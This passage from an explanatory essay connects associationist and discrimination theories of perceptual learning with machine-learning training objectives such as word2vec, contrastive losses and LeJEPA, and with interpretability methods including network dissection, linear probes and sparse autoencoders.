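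When Fiser and Aslin made some combinations of shapes equally frequent, participants still favoured those in which one shape reliably predicted the other, so they weren't merely counting how often two shapes occurred together. Two things can occur together often because both are common, even if neither predicts the other well. The result therefore strengthens the associationist's answer about food and forks.

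In *Encoding Multielement Scenes* (2005), Fiser and Aslin used larger groups, of three or more shapes. People learned a whole group, but the pairs inside it seemed no more familiar to them than chance pairs. This resembles Mill's account of ideas that merge until we no longer notice the ingredients. But the shapes were distinct figures in separate cells, so nobody had to learn to see them individually. The experiment shows how people can build larger units from shapes they can already tell apart. It doesn't show whether the shapes themselves began as parts or as wholes. Also, a familiar pair of shapes is a unit in memory, which isn't the same as one physical thing.

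### How can joining things help us tell them apart?

Goldstone names both kinds of change in his review. In unitization, a person who used to detect several parts comes to detect one unit that stands for the whole arrangement. In differentiation, a person comes to tell apart things that used to be indistinguishable. He treats both as mechanisms of perceptual learning, alongside changes in attention and the formation of detectors for particular stimuli.

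Association can even serve discrimination. In *Unitization During Category Learning* (2000), Goldstone asked people to sort line drawings into categories. In one condition, they had to check five parts of a drawing to sort it correctly. After long practice, they responded faster than they could have by combining evidence from five separately perceived parts. They seem to have joined the parts into a unit because they needed it to tell the categories apart.

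Association can also guide differentiation. Goldstone describes his earlier experiment in which people learned to sort squares into two categories, using one quality and ignoring another. Learning which squares belonged to which category made people better at noticing small differences in the relevant quality, especially near the boundary between the categories. This gives some experimental support to James's example of claret and burgundy, although here people also learned from the names which differences mattered.

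In *An Associative Theory of the Representation of Stimuli* (1989), Ian McLaren, Helen Kaye and Nicholas Mackintosh proposed that associations could make two similar things easier to distinguish even if nobody supplied names or rewards. In their theory, each stimulus consists of many small elements, and similar stimuli share some of them. For example, a rat might sometimes drink salty lemon water and sometimes sweet lemon water. The two drinks share the lemon but differ in the salt and sugar.

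1. When the rat drinks salty lemon water, the salt and lemon elements are active together, so links form between them. Links form between sugar and lemon in the same way.
2. Through these links, each element comes to predict the others. An element that the others already predict becomes less active and harder to learn about. In other words, it loses salience.
3. The rat tastes lemon in both drinks, so the lemon element gets twice as much exposure. It loses salience faster than the salt or the sugar.
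4. If the rat later becomes ill after salty lemon water, it learns to avoid mainly the salt. Sweet lemon water contains no salt, so the rat is more willing to drink it than a rat without the earlier experience would be.

As a simplified example, suppose every element starts with a salience of 1 and loses a fifth of its remaining salience at each exposure. After *n* exposures, its salience is 0.8ⁿ. If the rat has each drink five times, salt and sugar fall to 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. Lemon falls to 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, because it is in both drinks and so has had ten exposures. Salt is now about three times as salient as lemon. The full theory uses more complicated equations but works on the same principle.

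A second process helps the rat tell the two drinks apart if they alternate. After drinking salty lemon water, the rat expects salt when it tastes lemon. The next drink has lemon and sugar but no salt, so the sugar acquires an inhibitory link to the salt: tasting sugar suppresses the expectation of salt. Salt comes to suppress the expectation of sugar in the same way. Sweet lemon water then no longer makes the rat expect salt, so what the rat has learned about salt has less effect on how it treats sweet lemon water.

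The links also make a complicated object easier to recognise as the same thing. An animal takes in only some of the object's elements at one glance, and different ones at the next. If the elements have become linked, those it takes in can activate the rest, so the two glances produce more similar responses. This effect is called unitization. McLaren and colleagues therefore explain both unitization and differentiation with the same set of links.

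Michelle Symonds and Hall tested the theory with rats and flavours in *Perceptual Learning in Flavor Aversion Conditioning* (1995). Rats that had alternated between two similar drinks later distinguished them better than rats that had drunk all of one before starting on the other. Inhibitory links can explain this difference, but the shared flavour's loss of salience can't, because both groups had tasted that flavour equally often. The Gibsons could also have explained the result, since alternation makes two things easier to compare.

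Matthew Mundy, Robert Honey and Dominic Dwyer tested these explanations against each other in *Simultaneous Presentation of Similar Stimuli Produces Perceptual Learning in Human Picture Processing* (2007). They let people study similar pictures either side by side or in alternation. People learned to distinguish faces better when they saw them side by side. The associative theory predicts the opposite, because the distinctive features of two faces shown together also occur together, and links between those features should make the faces harder to tell apart. At least in people, comparison seems to contribute something that these links don't explain, which is much closer to Martineau's example of a viewer with a red ball and a white one.

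The associative theory is nevertheless a reply to the argument that discrimination must always come before association. The links between lemon, salt and sugar form before the rat can easily tell the drinks apart, and they are part of the reason it later can. The theory does assume that the rat's nervous system responds to lemon and salt with at least partly different elements. James would have objected to calling these elements the rat's first sensations, but McLaren and colleagues' theory doesn't require them to be sensations.

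## Is a training objective a form of association or of discrimination?

McLaren and colleagues used one set of links to explain both how a rat associates flavours and how it tells drinks apart. Nobody can observe those links directly, but a network's training objective is an explicit formula, so we can work out which embeddings minimise the loss and check whether they record what occurs together, what differs, or both.

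A simple case is word2vec, a program from 2013 that learns word embeddings from plain text. Its task is to sort real pairs of words from random ones. If "fork" and "plate" stand within a few words of each other, they are a real pair. The program then draws *k* other words at random, called negative samples, and pairs "fork" with each of them. Every word has two embeddings, *w* for when it is the word in question and *c* for when it is a neighbour. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products gives the pair's score, w·c. For one real pair and its *k* random ones, the loss is

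loss = −log σ(w·c) − log σ(−w·c₁) − … − log σ(−w·cₖ)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns a score into a probability that the pair is real, and c₁ to cₖ belong to the randomly drawn words. The loss falls when real pairs score high and random pairs score low.

This looks like pure discrimination. But Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which scores make the loss lowest, and they turn out to measure association:

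1. Suppose the text contains T real pairs in all. The word occurs in n(w) of them, the neighbour in n(c), and the two together in n(w,c). Random drawing also produces this pair, about r = k·n(w)·n(c)/T times.
2. If *x* is the pair's score, all the terms in the total loss that involve the pair add up to −n(w,c)·log σ(x) − r·log σ(−x).
3. This sum is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when n(w,c)·σ(−x) = r·σ(x).
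4. Since σ(x)/σ(−x) = eˣ, it follows that eˣ = n(w,c)/r. This is the number of real occurrences of the pair divided by the number of random ones.
5. Taking logarithms gives x = log [n(w,c)·T / (n(w)·n(c))] − log k.

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words, the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. So the best score is PMI − log k.

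### Forks, cats and plates

Suppose we have 1,000 scenes, with a fork in 100 of them, a plate in 200 and both in 80. If forks and plates appeared independently, we would expect a fork in a tenth of the 200 scenes with a plate, or 20. They appear together four times as often, so their PMI is log 4, or 1.39. A cat also appears in 100 scenes, but only 5 of these have a plate. That is a quarter of the 20 we would expect, so the PMI of cat and plate is log 0.25, or −1.39.

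A table appears in 800 of the scenes, and 160 of those also contain a plate. Tables and plates therefore occur together twice as often as forks and plates, but their PMI is zero because 160 is exactly the number expected by chance. PMI corrects for how common things are, much as Fiser and Aslin's participants seemed to do when they favoured shapes that predicted each other.

We can get the same numbers from the sorting task. With one random pair for every real one (k = 1), the fork and the plate turn up together 80 times in real pairs and about 20 times in random ones. The best estimate of the probability that such a pair is real is therefore 0.8. The odds are four to one, and their logarithm is again 1.39. With five random pairs for every real one, both scores fall by log 5, to −0.22 for fork and plate and −3.00 for cat and plate, but the gap between them stays at 2.77.

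The derivation assumes that each pair's score can vary independently of the others, which requires very long embeddings. In shorter embeddings the scores constrain one another, and the loss favours accuracy on frequent pairs. Levy and Goldberg trained word2vec on about 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and measured how far its objective fell short of the best possible value. With k = 1, the shortfall was 31.4% for embeddings of 100 numbers and 7.4% for embeddings of 1,000 numbers. A table filled in directly from the word counts, with negative values set to zero, came within a ten-thousandth of a per cent. But word2vec did better on word analogies than such tables did after being compressed into short embeddings with a standard technique from linear algebra. Levy and Goldberg suspected this was because word2vec's loss gives more weight to frequent pairs. PMI is the target of this training, but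 a trained network only approximates it, and accuracy may matter more for some pairs than for others.

A high score for fork and plate also doesn't mean that the two words have similar embeddings, because the score compares fork's *w* with plate's *c*. Fork will be close to spoon if both have similar scores with plate, soup, drawer and everything else. If two words had the same PMI with every neighbour, nothing in the loss would make their embeddings differ. Mill's coalescing merges things that occur together, whereas this loss makes words alike when they occur with the same other words, so the result is closer to a category such as cutlery than to a single object.

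The same fact explains how the network tells things apart. Fork and cat need different embeddings because they occur with different things. James had suggested that we learn to tell claret from burgundy in the same way.

### Choosing the true partner

Networks for images and sound often learn by comparing several candidates at once. van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced a widely used contrastive loss of this kind, called InfoNCE. The network receives an input *x*, such as a stretch of speech, and N candidates. One of these really follows *x* in the recording and the rest are random draws. If s(x, y) is the score for a candidate *y*, and y₁ is the true one, then

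loss = −log [e^s(x,y₁) / (e^s(x,y₁) + … + e^s(x,y_N))]

The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the true candidate, so *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) describes the method as turning embedding learning into a classification problem.

The best scores follow from Bayes' rule. If candidate *i* is the true partner, it came from p(y|x), the distribution of things that go with *x*, and all the others came from p(y), the distribution of things in general. The probability that *i* is the true one is therefore its ratio p(yᵢ|x)/p(yᵢ), divided by the sum of these ratios over all the candidates. The network's fraction matches this probability when

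s(x, y) = log [p(y|x)/p(y)] + c(x)

*Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (Sordoni, Dziri and colleagues, 2021) points out that the first term is again PMI. The second term can be any number that depends only on *x*. The loss doesn't determine it, because adding the same amount to every candidate's score leaves the fraction unchanged. The number of candidates doesn't affect the best scores.

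Suppose *x* is a plate and the two candidates are a fork and a cat. Forks appear in 40% of scenes with plates and in 10% of all scenes, a ratio of 4. Cats appear in 2.5% of scenes with plates and in 10% of all scenes, a ratio of 0.25. The best network gives the fork a probability of 4/4.25, or 0.94. Scores of 1.39 and −1.39 would produce this probability, but so would 11.39 and 8.61. The network has learned that forks go with plates better than cats do, but it has not learned an absolute scale of association. For this reason, *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) warns against estimating the total shared information directly from the scores.

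If the same network embeds both *x* and *y*, and the score is the dot product of their embeddings, swapping *x* and *y* doesn't change the score, so the free term can't vary with *x*. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) concludes that such learning may come down to finding "an embedding in which similarity equals PMI". The proof holds only in an idealised world where each observation preserves everything about an event, which a crop showing a dog's tail doesn't do. The paper also gives some evidence from real data. It arranges colours by how often they occur together in photographs, and the result resembles both the arrangement people perceive and the one obtained from language models.

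Even if the result is always PMI, discrimination is more than a convenient way to measure association, because the random candidates also affect what the network learns. Sordoni and colleagues give the example of a stick with an embossed pattern. A network may find the true partner by the stick's overall shape, and might need a great many wrong candidates before the pattern helped. They therefore choose wrong candidates that already share the obvious properties, so that only the finer ones distinguish the true partner. Martineau did much the same when he replaced the red ball with a white one, which left only colour for the viewer to notice.

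van den Oord and colleagues have an experimental result that fits this explanation. After training networks on speech, they used a linear probe to test how well the activations distinguished 41 speech sounds. When the wrong candidates came from other recordings by a mixture of speakers, the probe was right 57.3% of the time. When they came from other recordings by the same speaker, it was right 64.6% of the time. Presumably the voice alone often gave away the true candidate in the first case, while in the second the network had to attend to the sounds.

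In the formula, drawing the wrong candidates from the same speaker makes p(y) the distribution of sounds in that speaker's recordings. The score then measures how well *x* predicts *y* beyond what the voice predicts. So although the score measures association, the choice of wrong candidates determines which associations are worth learning.

### What stops everything from becoming one thing?

A network trained only to match two crops of a photograph, with no wrong candidates to reject, can collapse. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) distinguishes complete collapse, in which all embeddings are nearly identical, from dimensional collapse, in which they differ only along a few directions.

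With InfoNCE, a constant embedding gives every candidate the same score, so the true one among 256 candidates gets a probability of 1/256 and the loss is log 256, or 5.55. The network can do better only by giving different inputs different embeddings. Wang and Isola named the loss's two requirements alignment and uniformity in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (2020). Alignment means that paired inputs have close embeddings, and uniformity means embeddings overall are spread evenly over a sphere.

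SimCLR, a contrastive method for images, prevents collapse in this way. It takes two altered crops of each photograph as a real pair and uses crops of other photographs as the wrong candidates. It separates photographs regardless of what they show, so two pictures of the same dog taken a second apart count as different, just like a picture of a dog and one of a lorry. If dogs still end up close together, there must be another reason. Aubret and colleagues mention one theory, that crops of different photographs overlap in appearance. A patch of fur from one picture may look like a patch from another, and since training links each patch to its own dog's head, it also links the two heads indirectly.

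BYOL and DINO have no wrong candidates. Each trains a student network to match the output of a teacher network, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. Gradient descent changes only the student. BYOL's student also has a small extra network that predicts the teacher's embedding. A constant embedding would still make BYOL's loss zero, but training doesn't normally reach it. Balestriero and LeCun note that without the predictor and the teacher, such networks collapse and perform no better than chance. DINO also subtracts a running average from the teacher's outputs, then exaggerates the remaining differences.

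VICReg puts the separation back into the loss, but applies it across a batch of photographs instead of to pairs. One term keeps each number in the embedding varying from photograph to photograph. Another discourages any two numbers from rising and falling together.

LeJEPA goes further and specifies the shape that the embeddings should have. Taken together, they should form an isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud with the same bell-curve spread in every direction. The program checks this by projecting the cloud onto random directions and comparing each projection with a bell curve. The loss is

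loss = (1 − λ) × (disagreement between crops) + λ × (departure from the bell curve)

and Balestriero and LeCun recommend λ = 0.05. They chose the round cloud because it gives the lowest worst-case error when nobody knows what the embeddings will later be used for. If the check covers only the average and spread of each projection, and there are enough projections, LeJEPA turns into VICReg.

However, Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, found that the check can miss partial collapse. They constructed batches of 256 embeddings that varied in only 32 of their 64 dimensions but otherwise fitted the check as closely as possible, and the check accepted 90% of the batches. They also showed that the two parts of the loss conflict. An ambiguous photograph, whose crops get rather different embeddings, adds less to the disagreement if its embeddings are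 short. Joining therefore favours short embeddings for ambiguous photographs, whereas the check favours a round cloud, in which an embedding's length is unrelated to its direction.

In the paper's version of the loss, dropping the requirement that an embedding's length be independent of its direction raised accuracy from 80.0% to 81.0% on photographs from a hundred categories. So a rule for spreading embeddings out can be too strict if it doesn't account for which photographs are hard to tell apart.

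### Does collapse follow James's law of fusion?

James held that everything that can fuse does, and that nothing separates unless it must. A network trained only on alignment seems to fit this law perfectly. Its loss doesn't require any two photographs to have different embeddings, so all of them can end up with the same one. Adding wrong candidates to the training makes some separation necessary.

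But James was describing impressions that reach one mind together, such as the flavours in a sauce, whereas a collapsed network gives the same embedding to photographs it may have seen weeks apart during training. Such a network has stopped responding to the difference between dogs and lorries, rather than fusing a dog with its lawn into a larger whole.

Another difference is that James's learner starts with fusion, whereas a badly designed training run ends in collapse. Before training, a network with random weights usually gives different inputs different embeddings. In the speech experiments, van den Oord and colleagues found that a linear probe on an untrained network identified the right sound 27.6% of the time. Some sounds are more common than others, so always guessing the most common one would be right more than one time in 41, but the untrained embeddings clearly preserved some differences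 between sounds that collapse would have erased.

BYOL further complicates the comparison, because its embeddings stay apart even though its loss doesn't require it. We could say that the "must" comes from the training procedure instead, but that would be a much looser law than James's, since he looked for the cause of separation in what a person had experienced.

### Predicting words, pixels and names

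A language model trained on next-token prediction also chooses among candidates, which are all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its vocabulary. For a text *x*, the loss is lowest when the score of each possible next token *z* is log p(z|x) + c(x). This equals the PMI of *z* and *x*, plus log p(z), plus c(x). The only difference from InfoNCE is the log p(z) term, which gives common words such as "the" a higher score in every context. *A Simple Language Model based on PMI Matrix Approximations* (2017) removes this difference by applying word2vec's loss to each word and the text before it.

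*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) studies a simplified model in which training can give each text any embedding. The embeddings come to reflect a table of which tokens ever follow which texts, with the average for each text subtracted. If only two tokens in a vocabulary of ten can follow a text, those two get 0.8 and the other eight get −0.2. The table of co-occurrence therefore also records which tokens don't follow a text. In the paper's small example of sentences about living things, the strongest pattern in this table separates animals from plants. "Dog" and "shark" are both on the animal side because similar descriptions precede them.

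Masked prediction, in which the network restores a hidden part of the input, is the same kind of choice when the input is text, except that the network can use the words on both sides of the gap. With pixels there may be no list of candidates. If the loss is the squared error, the best guess is the average of everything that could fill the gap, given the visible part, so it depends on which things have occurred together. Balestriero and LeCun explain that having to restore the input also prevents collapse, since one constant embedding can't reproduce two different pictures. Having to restore the input also makes the network keep many differences that have little to do with objects. Van den Oord and colleagues point out that an image may contain thousands of bits of information, whereas ten bits are enough to pick out one of 1,024 categories.

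Supervised classification joins photographs to names and separates photographs with different names. Postman would have recognised it as connecting stimuli to responses. The embeddings can't all become identical, because the same embedding would then have to go with every name, but the loss doesn't require two photographs of dogs to have different embeddings. James's law fits better here, since the network mostly keeps the differences that the names require. Van den Oord and colleagues remark that features trained for classification tend to lack colour information and the ability to count. Such a network could call our two dogs "dog" without representing that there are two of them, or that one is brown.

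### What does each objective take as given?

All of these objectives involve some joining and some separating, though in BYOL the separating comes from the training procedure. They differ more in the units they start from.

| Objective | What it joins | What it separates | Units it starts from |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | A word and its neighbours | Real pairs from random ones | Words |
| SimCLR | Two crops of one photograph | Crops of different photographs | The image frame |
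| BYOL and DINO | Two crops of one photograph | Nothing by direct comparison; the student and teacher are unequal | The image frame |
| VICReg and LeJEPA | Two crops of one photograph | Embeddings across a batch | The image frame |
| Next-token prediction | A text and its next token | That token from the rest of the vocabulary | Tokens |
| Masked prediction of pixels | The visible and hidden parts | Inputs that need different restorations | Pixels, often grouped in patches |
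| Supervised classification | A photograph and a name | Photographs with different names | Class labels and the image frame |

In these networks, items can be distinct without discrimination, contrary to the premise of the argument that discrimination must come before association. Levy and Goldberg gave word2vec a list of 189,533 separate words, so the program could associate "fork" with "plate" without learning where one word ends and the next begins. A language model also relies on a tokenizer, which divides the text before training starts. Many tokenizers begin with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merge the pair that most often occurs side by side, so the units that the language model learns to associate were themselves formed by association.

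But the argument applies in another form when the ready-made unit is the name of an object. The word "fork" exists because people have long told forks from spoons and knives. A network that learns what goes with "fork" inherits that distinction, just as one that learns from the label "dog" inherits the distinction between dogs and other things. Word2vec therefore shows that association can organise object categories that people have already named, but it is much weaker evidence that association can discover them.

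A patch grid doesn't supply any such distinction. In their image experiments, van den Oord and colleagues cut each picture into a seven-by-seven grid of overlapping squares. One square may contain half a dog's ear and some of the lawn, while the rest of the ear is in the next. The squares are distinct because they are in different places, which is enough for a network to learn that one kind of square predicts another. This setup is closest to Mill's situation, in which objects have to be formed from smaller pieces, except that Mill's pieces were qualities such as colour and hardness, and a square contains whatever falls inside it.

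The image frame has the opposite problem, because it usually contains more than one object. A loss that pairs two crops treats the whole photograph as a single thing. Aubret and colleagues estimate that, with standard settings, the two crops show different kinds of object about 15% of the time. Such training is closer to James's starting point, where the dog and the lawn form one whole that has yet to be divided.

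In the photograph of the two dogs, the brown dog's head forms a real pair with the white dog's tail just as it does with its own, and the loss rewards the network equally for bringing either pair together. Over many photographs, brown heads may well occur with brown tails more often than with white ones, so association could still favour the right match. But that would be a fact about dogs in general, and it would not help the network match heads to tails in a photograph of two brown dogs.

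## How do researchers find object features in a network?

A training objective limits which embeddings a network can learn, but many sets of features could meet the same objective. A network that distinguishes photographs of bedrooms from photographs of kitchens might have a unit for beds, or it might rely on wallpaper and the colour of the light. Researchers have to examine the trained network to find out which it uses.

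Bolei Zhou and colleagues did this in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2015). They trained a network on about 2.4 million photographs with labels for 205 kinds of scene, such as "bedroom" or "art gallery". No label named an object. They then studied the units in three steps:

1. They ran many photographs through the network and kept the ones that activated a unit most.
2. They covered a small square of each of these photographs and measured how much the unit's activation changed. Repeating this with the square in thousands of positions showed which region the unit responded to.
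3. They showed people these regions, asked for a word or phrase that described them, and asked which pictures didn't fit it.

Many units in the later layers responded to objects such as beds, lamps and buildings, while units in the first layers mostly responded to colours and simple textures. Zhou and colleagues also removed regions from photographs one at a time, as long as the network still classified the scene correctly. The bed remained in 87% of the reduced bedroom photographs.

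The network probably developed a unit for beds because beds help identify bedrooms. Both sides of the old dispute can accept this. An associationist would say that beds and the label "bedroom" keep occurring together, and Martineau could answer that a bed distinguishes a bedroom from a kitchen.

### Scoring a unit against human outlines

Asking people about every unit is slow, so David Bau, Zhou and colleagues automated the last step in *Network Dissection* (2017). They gathered about 63,000 photographs with human labels for nearly 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. The labels for most concepts mark the exact pixels where the concept appears.

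For each unit, a program finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all the photographs. The unit counts as "on" wherever it exceeds this level. The program then compares the "on" region with the human outlines of a concept, adding up the areas over all the photographs:

overlap score = (area that is in both) / (area that is in at least one)

Suppose dogs cover 10,000 pixels of the photographs and a unit is on for 3,000 pixels, 1,500 of them on dogs. The combined area is 10,000 + 3,000 − 1,500 = 11,500 pixels, so the score is 1,500 / 11,500, or about 0.13. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if its best score was above 0.04. In this example, just over 500 shared pixels would be enough, so a unit could count as a dog detector even if more than four-fifths of its region lay outside any dog.

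The researchers therefore asked people to check the program's labels. In the last convolutional layer of a scene network, 194 of the 256 units had an earlier human description that new raters agreed with. For these units, the raters accepted 71% of the program's labels, compared with 91% of labels from another person.

Bau and colleagues also replaced the units with random mixtures of those units. The mixtures carried the same information, since a later layer could undo the mixing, but far fewer of them matched a concept. So the match between objects and single units came from training and would not appear in an arbitrary set of directions.

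A unit can be active where dogs appear in images without affecting the network's answer. To test whether it has an effect, researchers use ablation, which means setting the unit's activation to zero and seeing what changes. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau and colleagues removed the four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts, and accuracy on ski resorts fell from about 81% to 64%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing the top 20 of the layer's 512 units brought it close to guessing, while accuracy on scenes in general fell only slightly. This shows that the network used those units, but their labels could still be wrong, because a unit labelled "snow" might respond to any bright white surface.

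### Training a probe

A linear probe starts from the other end, with a question such as "is there a dog?". Researchers run labelled photographs through the network, collect the embeddings, and train a simple classifier on them while the network itself stays fixed:

probability of a dog = σ(v·h + b)

Here h is the photograph's embedding, v is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a probability. If the probe works on new photographs, v is a direction in the embedding that helps distinguish pictures with dogs from pictures without them.

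A probe's result depends on which other pictures are in its training set. If every dog stands on a lawn and every other photograph shows a street, a direction for lawns would separate the two groups as well as a direction for dogs. A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the direction. Some of the success may come from the raw input or from what the probe itself learns. We saw that a probe on an untrained speech network could identify more than a quarter of the sounds.

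In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check on probes that look for parts of speech, such as "noun" and "verb", in a language model's embeddings. For the control task, they gave every word an arbitrary tag, so that "dog" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 3. Nothing in the model's training involved these tags, so a probe could predict them only by memorising words.

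A linear probe was about 97% accurate on parts of speech and 71% on arbitrary tags. A more flexible probe with an extra layer was no better on parts of speech but reached 93% on the tags. The flexible probe's success on parts of speech is therefore much weaker evidence about the network. A probe for dogs needs the same kind of check, for instance with arbitrary labels for photographs or categories.

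### Why do single neurons respond to unrelated things?

A probe can only find features that researchers chose to test for. Examining single units avoids this limit, but many units respond to several unrelated things. One unit in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual explanation, which is superposition. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature has its own direction and the directions overlap.

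A layer with only two neurons might have to represent dogs, lorries and plates. A dog might produce the activations (1, 0), a lorry (0, 1) and a plate (0.71, 0.71). The first neuron then responds to dogs and plates, and the second to lorries and plates. Neither neuron therefore has a sensible label, although each kind of object has its own direction.

This arrangement works only if few features are present at once. Dog and lorry features, each at a strength of 0.71, would together produce the same activations as the plate feature.

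A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover such directions without being told what they are. It has a dictionary of latents, usually many more than the layer has neurons. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026), the layer gives 768 numbers for each location in a photograph, and the dictionary has 8,192 latents. The encoder calculates how active each latent is, and the decoder adds the latents back together:

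zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here x is the original list of activations and x̂ is the reconstruction. The activity of latent *i* is zᵢ. Its encoder weights eᵢ determine when it is active, and its decoder direction dᵢ is what it adds to the reconstruction. The constants b and cᵢ are also learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training lowers the loss

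loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with every active latent, and λ sets its strength. Some SAEs replace the penalty with a fixed limit, for example by keeping only the 32 most active latents for each input.

In the two-neuron example, the SAE could rewrite (0.71, 0.71) as a plate with activity 1, or as a dog and a lorry with activity 0.71 each. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is proportional to the total activity, which is 1 for the plate and 1.42 for the dog and lorry together. The penalty therefore favours the plate, which is usually right if dogs and lorries seldom appear together.

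But the same penalty can merge two things that always appear together. Suppose a network has separate directions for dogs, (1, 0), and leads, (0, 1), and every dog in the photographs is on a lead. Two latents would describe (1, 1) with a total activity of 2. A single latent that points halfway between them needs an activity of only 1.41, so the SAE would learn "dog on a lead". *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of merging among the known failures of SAEs. James made a similar claim about people, that we would never distinguish cold from wet if they always occurred together, but here the SAE does the merging, and the network itself may still represent dogs and leads separately.

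### Labelling a latent and testing the label

Sharma trained an SAE on one layer of a network that sorts photographs of aircraft into 70 families with 92.2% accuracy. The layer divides each photograph into a seven-by-seven grid. For each latent, Sharma collected the 50 grid squares that activated it most and looked for what they shared. One latent responded mainly to struts between the upper and lower wings of biplanes. Another responded mostly to rear landing gear and sometimes to engines, but only on Boeing 737s.

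The top images can't show whether the second latent tracks landing gear or the Boeing 737, because they also contain everything that usually accompanies the landing gear. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a latent whose top images show birds with pale tail feathers. The latent might track the colour, the position of the tail or whether the bird is flying.

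Researchers can test a latent's label by changing the photograph and checking whether the latent responds, or by changing the latent and checking how this affects the network. Sharma set one latent to zero, decoded the result and passed it on to the rest of the classifier. This kind of test needs two controls, one that zeroes a randomly chosen latent to measure the damage any such change does, and one that passes on the reconstruction with nothing zeroed to measure the damage the SAE does by itself.

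Gu and colleagues avoid the second problem by keeping the original activations and adding only the change in one latent:

new activations = x + (γ − 1)zᵢdᵢ

If γ is 1, nothing changes. A γ of 0 removes the latent's contribution, and a γ of 2 doubles it.

The effect should also be specific. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tests this in a small artificial network whose true features are known. It removes a latent and divides the drop in the target feature by the average change in all the others. A ratio near 1 means the removal affected the target feature no more than the rest. Such tests can fail for trivial reasons. One latent in the paper pointed in the opposite direction to its feature, and a program that raised the latent instead of lowering it measured an effect of exactly zero.

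### How well do latents match human concepts?

Klotz and colleagues compared latents with human annotations on two sets of photographs. One shows birds with labels for 312 attributes, such as a striped breast, and the other shows everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object. The embeddings came from two existing networks, CLIP and DINOv2. For each human label, a program looked for the latent that was active on the most nearly matching set of photographs, using the F1 score:

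F1 = 2 × (photographs with both) / (photographs with the latent active + photographs with the label)

If a latent is active on 100 photographs, 100 photographs show horses, and 60 are in both groups, the score is 120/200, or 0.6. The program could also combine several latents, since "striped breast" might need one for stripes and one for breasts.

A larger dictionary is more likely to match a concept by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. On the everyday scenes, combinations of latents from one type of SAE scored 0.34 higher than the untrained SAE with 256 latents and 0.40 higher with 2,048, so the latents match human concepts to some extent. But on the birds, every type of SAE scored well below linear probes trained on the same CLIP embeddings, so the embeddings contained information about the attributes that the latents did not isolate.

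Some of the mismatches bear on association. In one SAE, the top four images for the latent that best matched "sports ball" all showed tennis, but one had no visible ball. The latent apparently responded to the setting in which the ball usually occurs. Another latent, matched to birds with orange upper parts, also responded to birds with orange underparts.

To separate an object from the things that usually appear with it, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to edit photographs so that only one thing changed. They made 2,933 pairs of bird pictures, in which a plain breast might become a spotted one, and 2,534 pairs of scenes, in which an object such as an umbrella disappeared. A latent for umbrellas should be active before the umbrella is removed and inactive afterwards. Trained SAEs did clearly better on this test than untrained ones, whose scores were close to zero. Latents for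 things that stayed the same switched on or off in only about 12% of cases for the scenes and 21% for the birds.

However, SAEs that matched the labels better did not always respond better to the edits. On CLIP embeddings of birds, one common type of SAE matched the labels increasingly well as its dictionary grew from 128 to 2,048 latents, but its response to the edits peaked early and then dropped sharply. Some of its best-matching latents probably represented things that tend to accompany the labelled attribute rather than the attribute itself.

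Chiaburu and colleagues labeled latents without using a fixed list of concepts. They cut each photograph into 16 squares and had one model describe each square. A language model received the descriptions for five photographs that strongly activated a latent, along with the latent's activity in each square, and wrote a label. The language model then used this label to predict the latent's activity in ten other photographs. The label's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, so 1 would be perfect and 0 useless.

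The average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across 27 combinations of SAE, network and set of photographs, even though the SAEs reproduced 89% to 99% of the variation in the embeddings. An SAE can therefore reproduce a network's activations closely even when its latents are hard to describe.

The low scores may be partly due to the descriptions, which leave out much of what a picture shows. Shuffling the descriptions reduced one SAE's score from 0.35 to about zero, so they did carry useful information. The language model's scores for individual photographs had a correlation of 0.62 with those from a survey of 16 people. That comparison used only 14 photographs, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87.

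### Do trained latents beat random ones?

If an SAE finds a network's real features, it should do much better than one whose directions are largely random. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested this on language models. Its strongest baseline kept each latent's decoder direction close to its random starting point and trained the rest of the SAE normally.

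In one test, a language model used a written label for a latent to judge which passages of text would activate it. The baseline scored 0.88 and the fully trained SAE 0.90, where guessing would give 0.5. When a probe could use only one latent to identify a concept, the baseline scored 0.66 and the SAE 0.72. In a test of editing facts by changing latents, the baseline scored 0.73 and the SAE 0.72.

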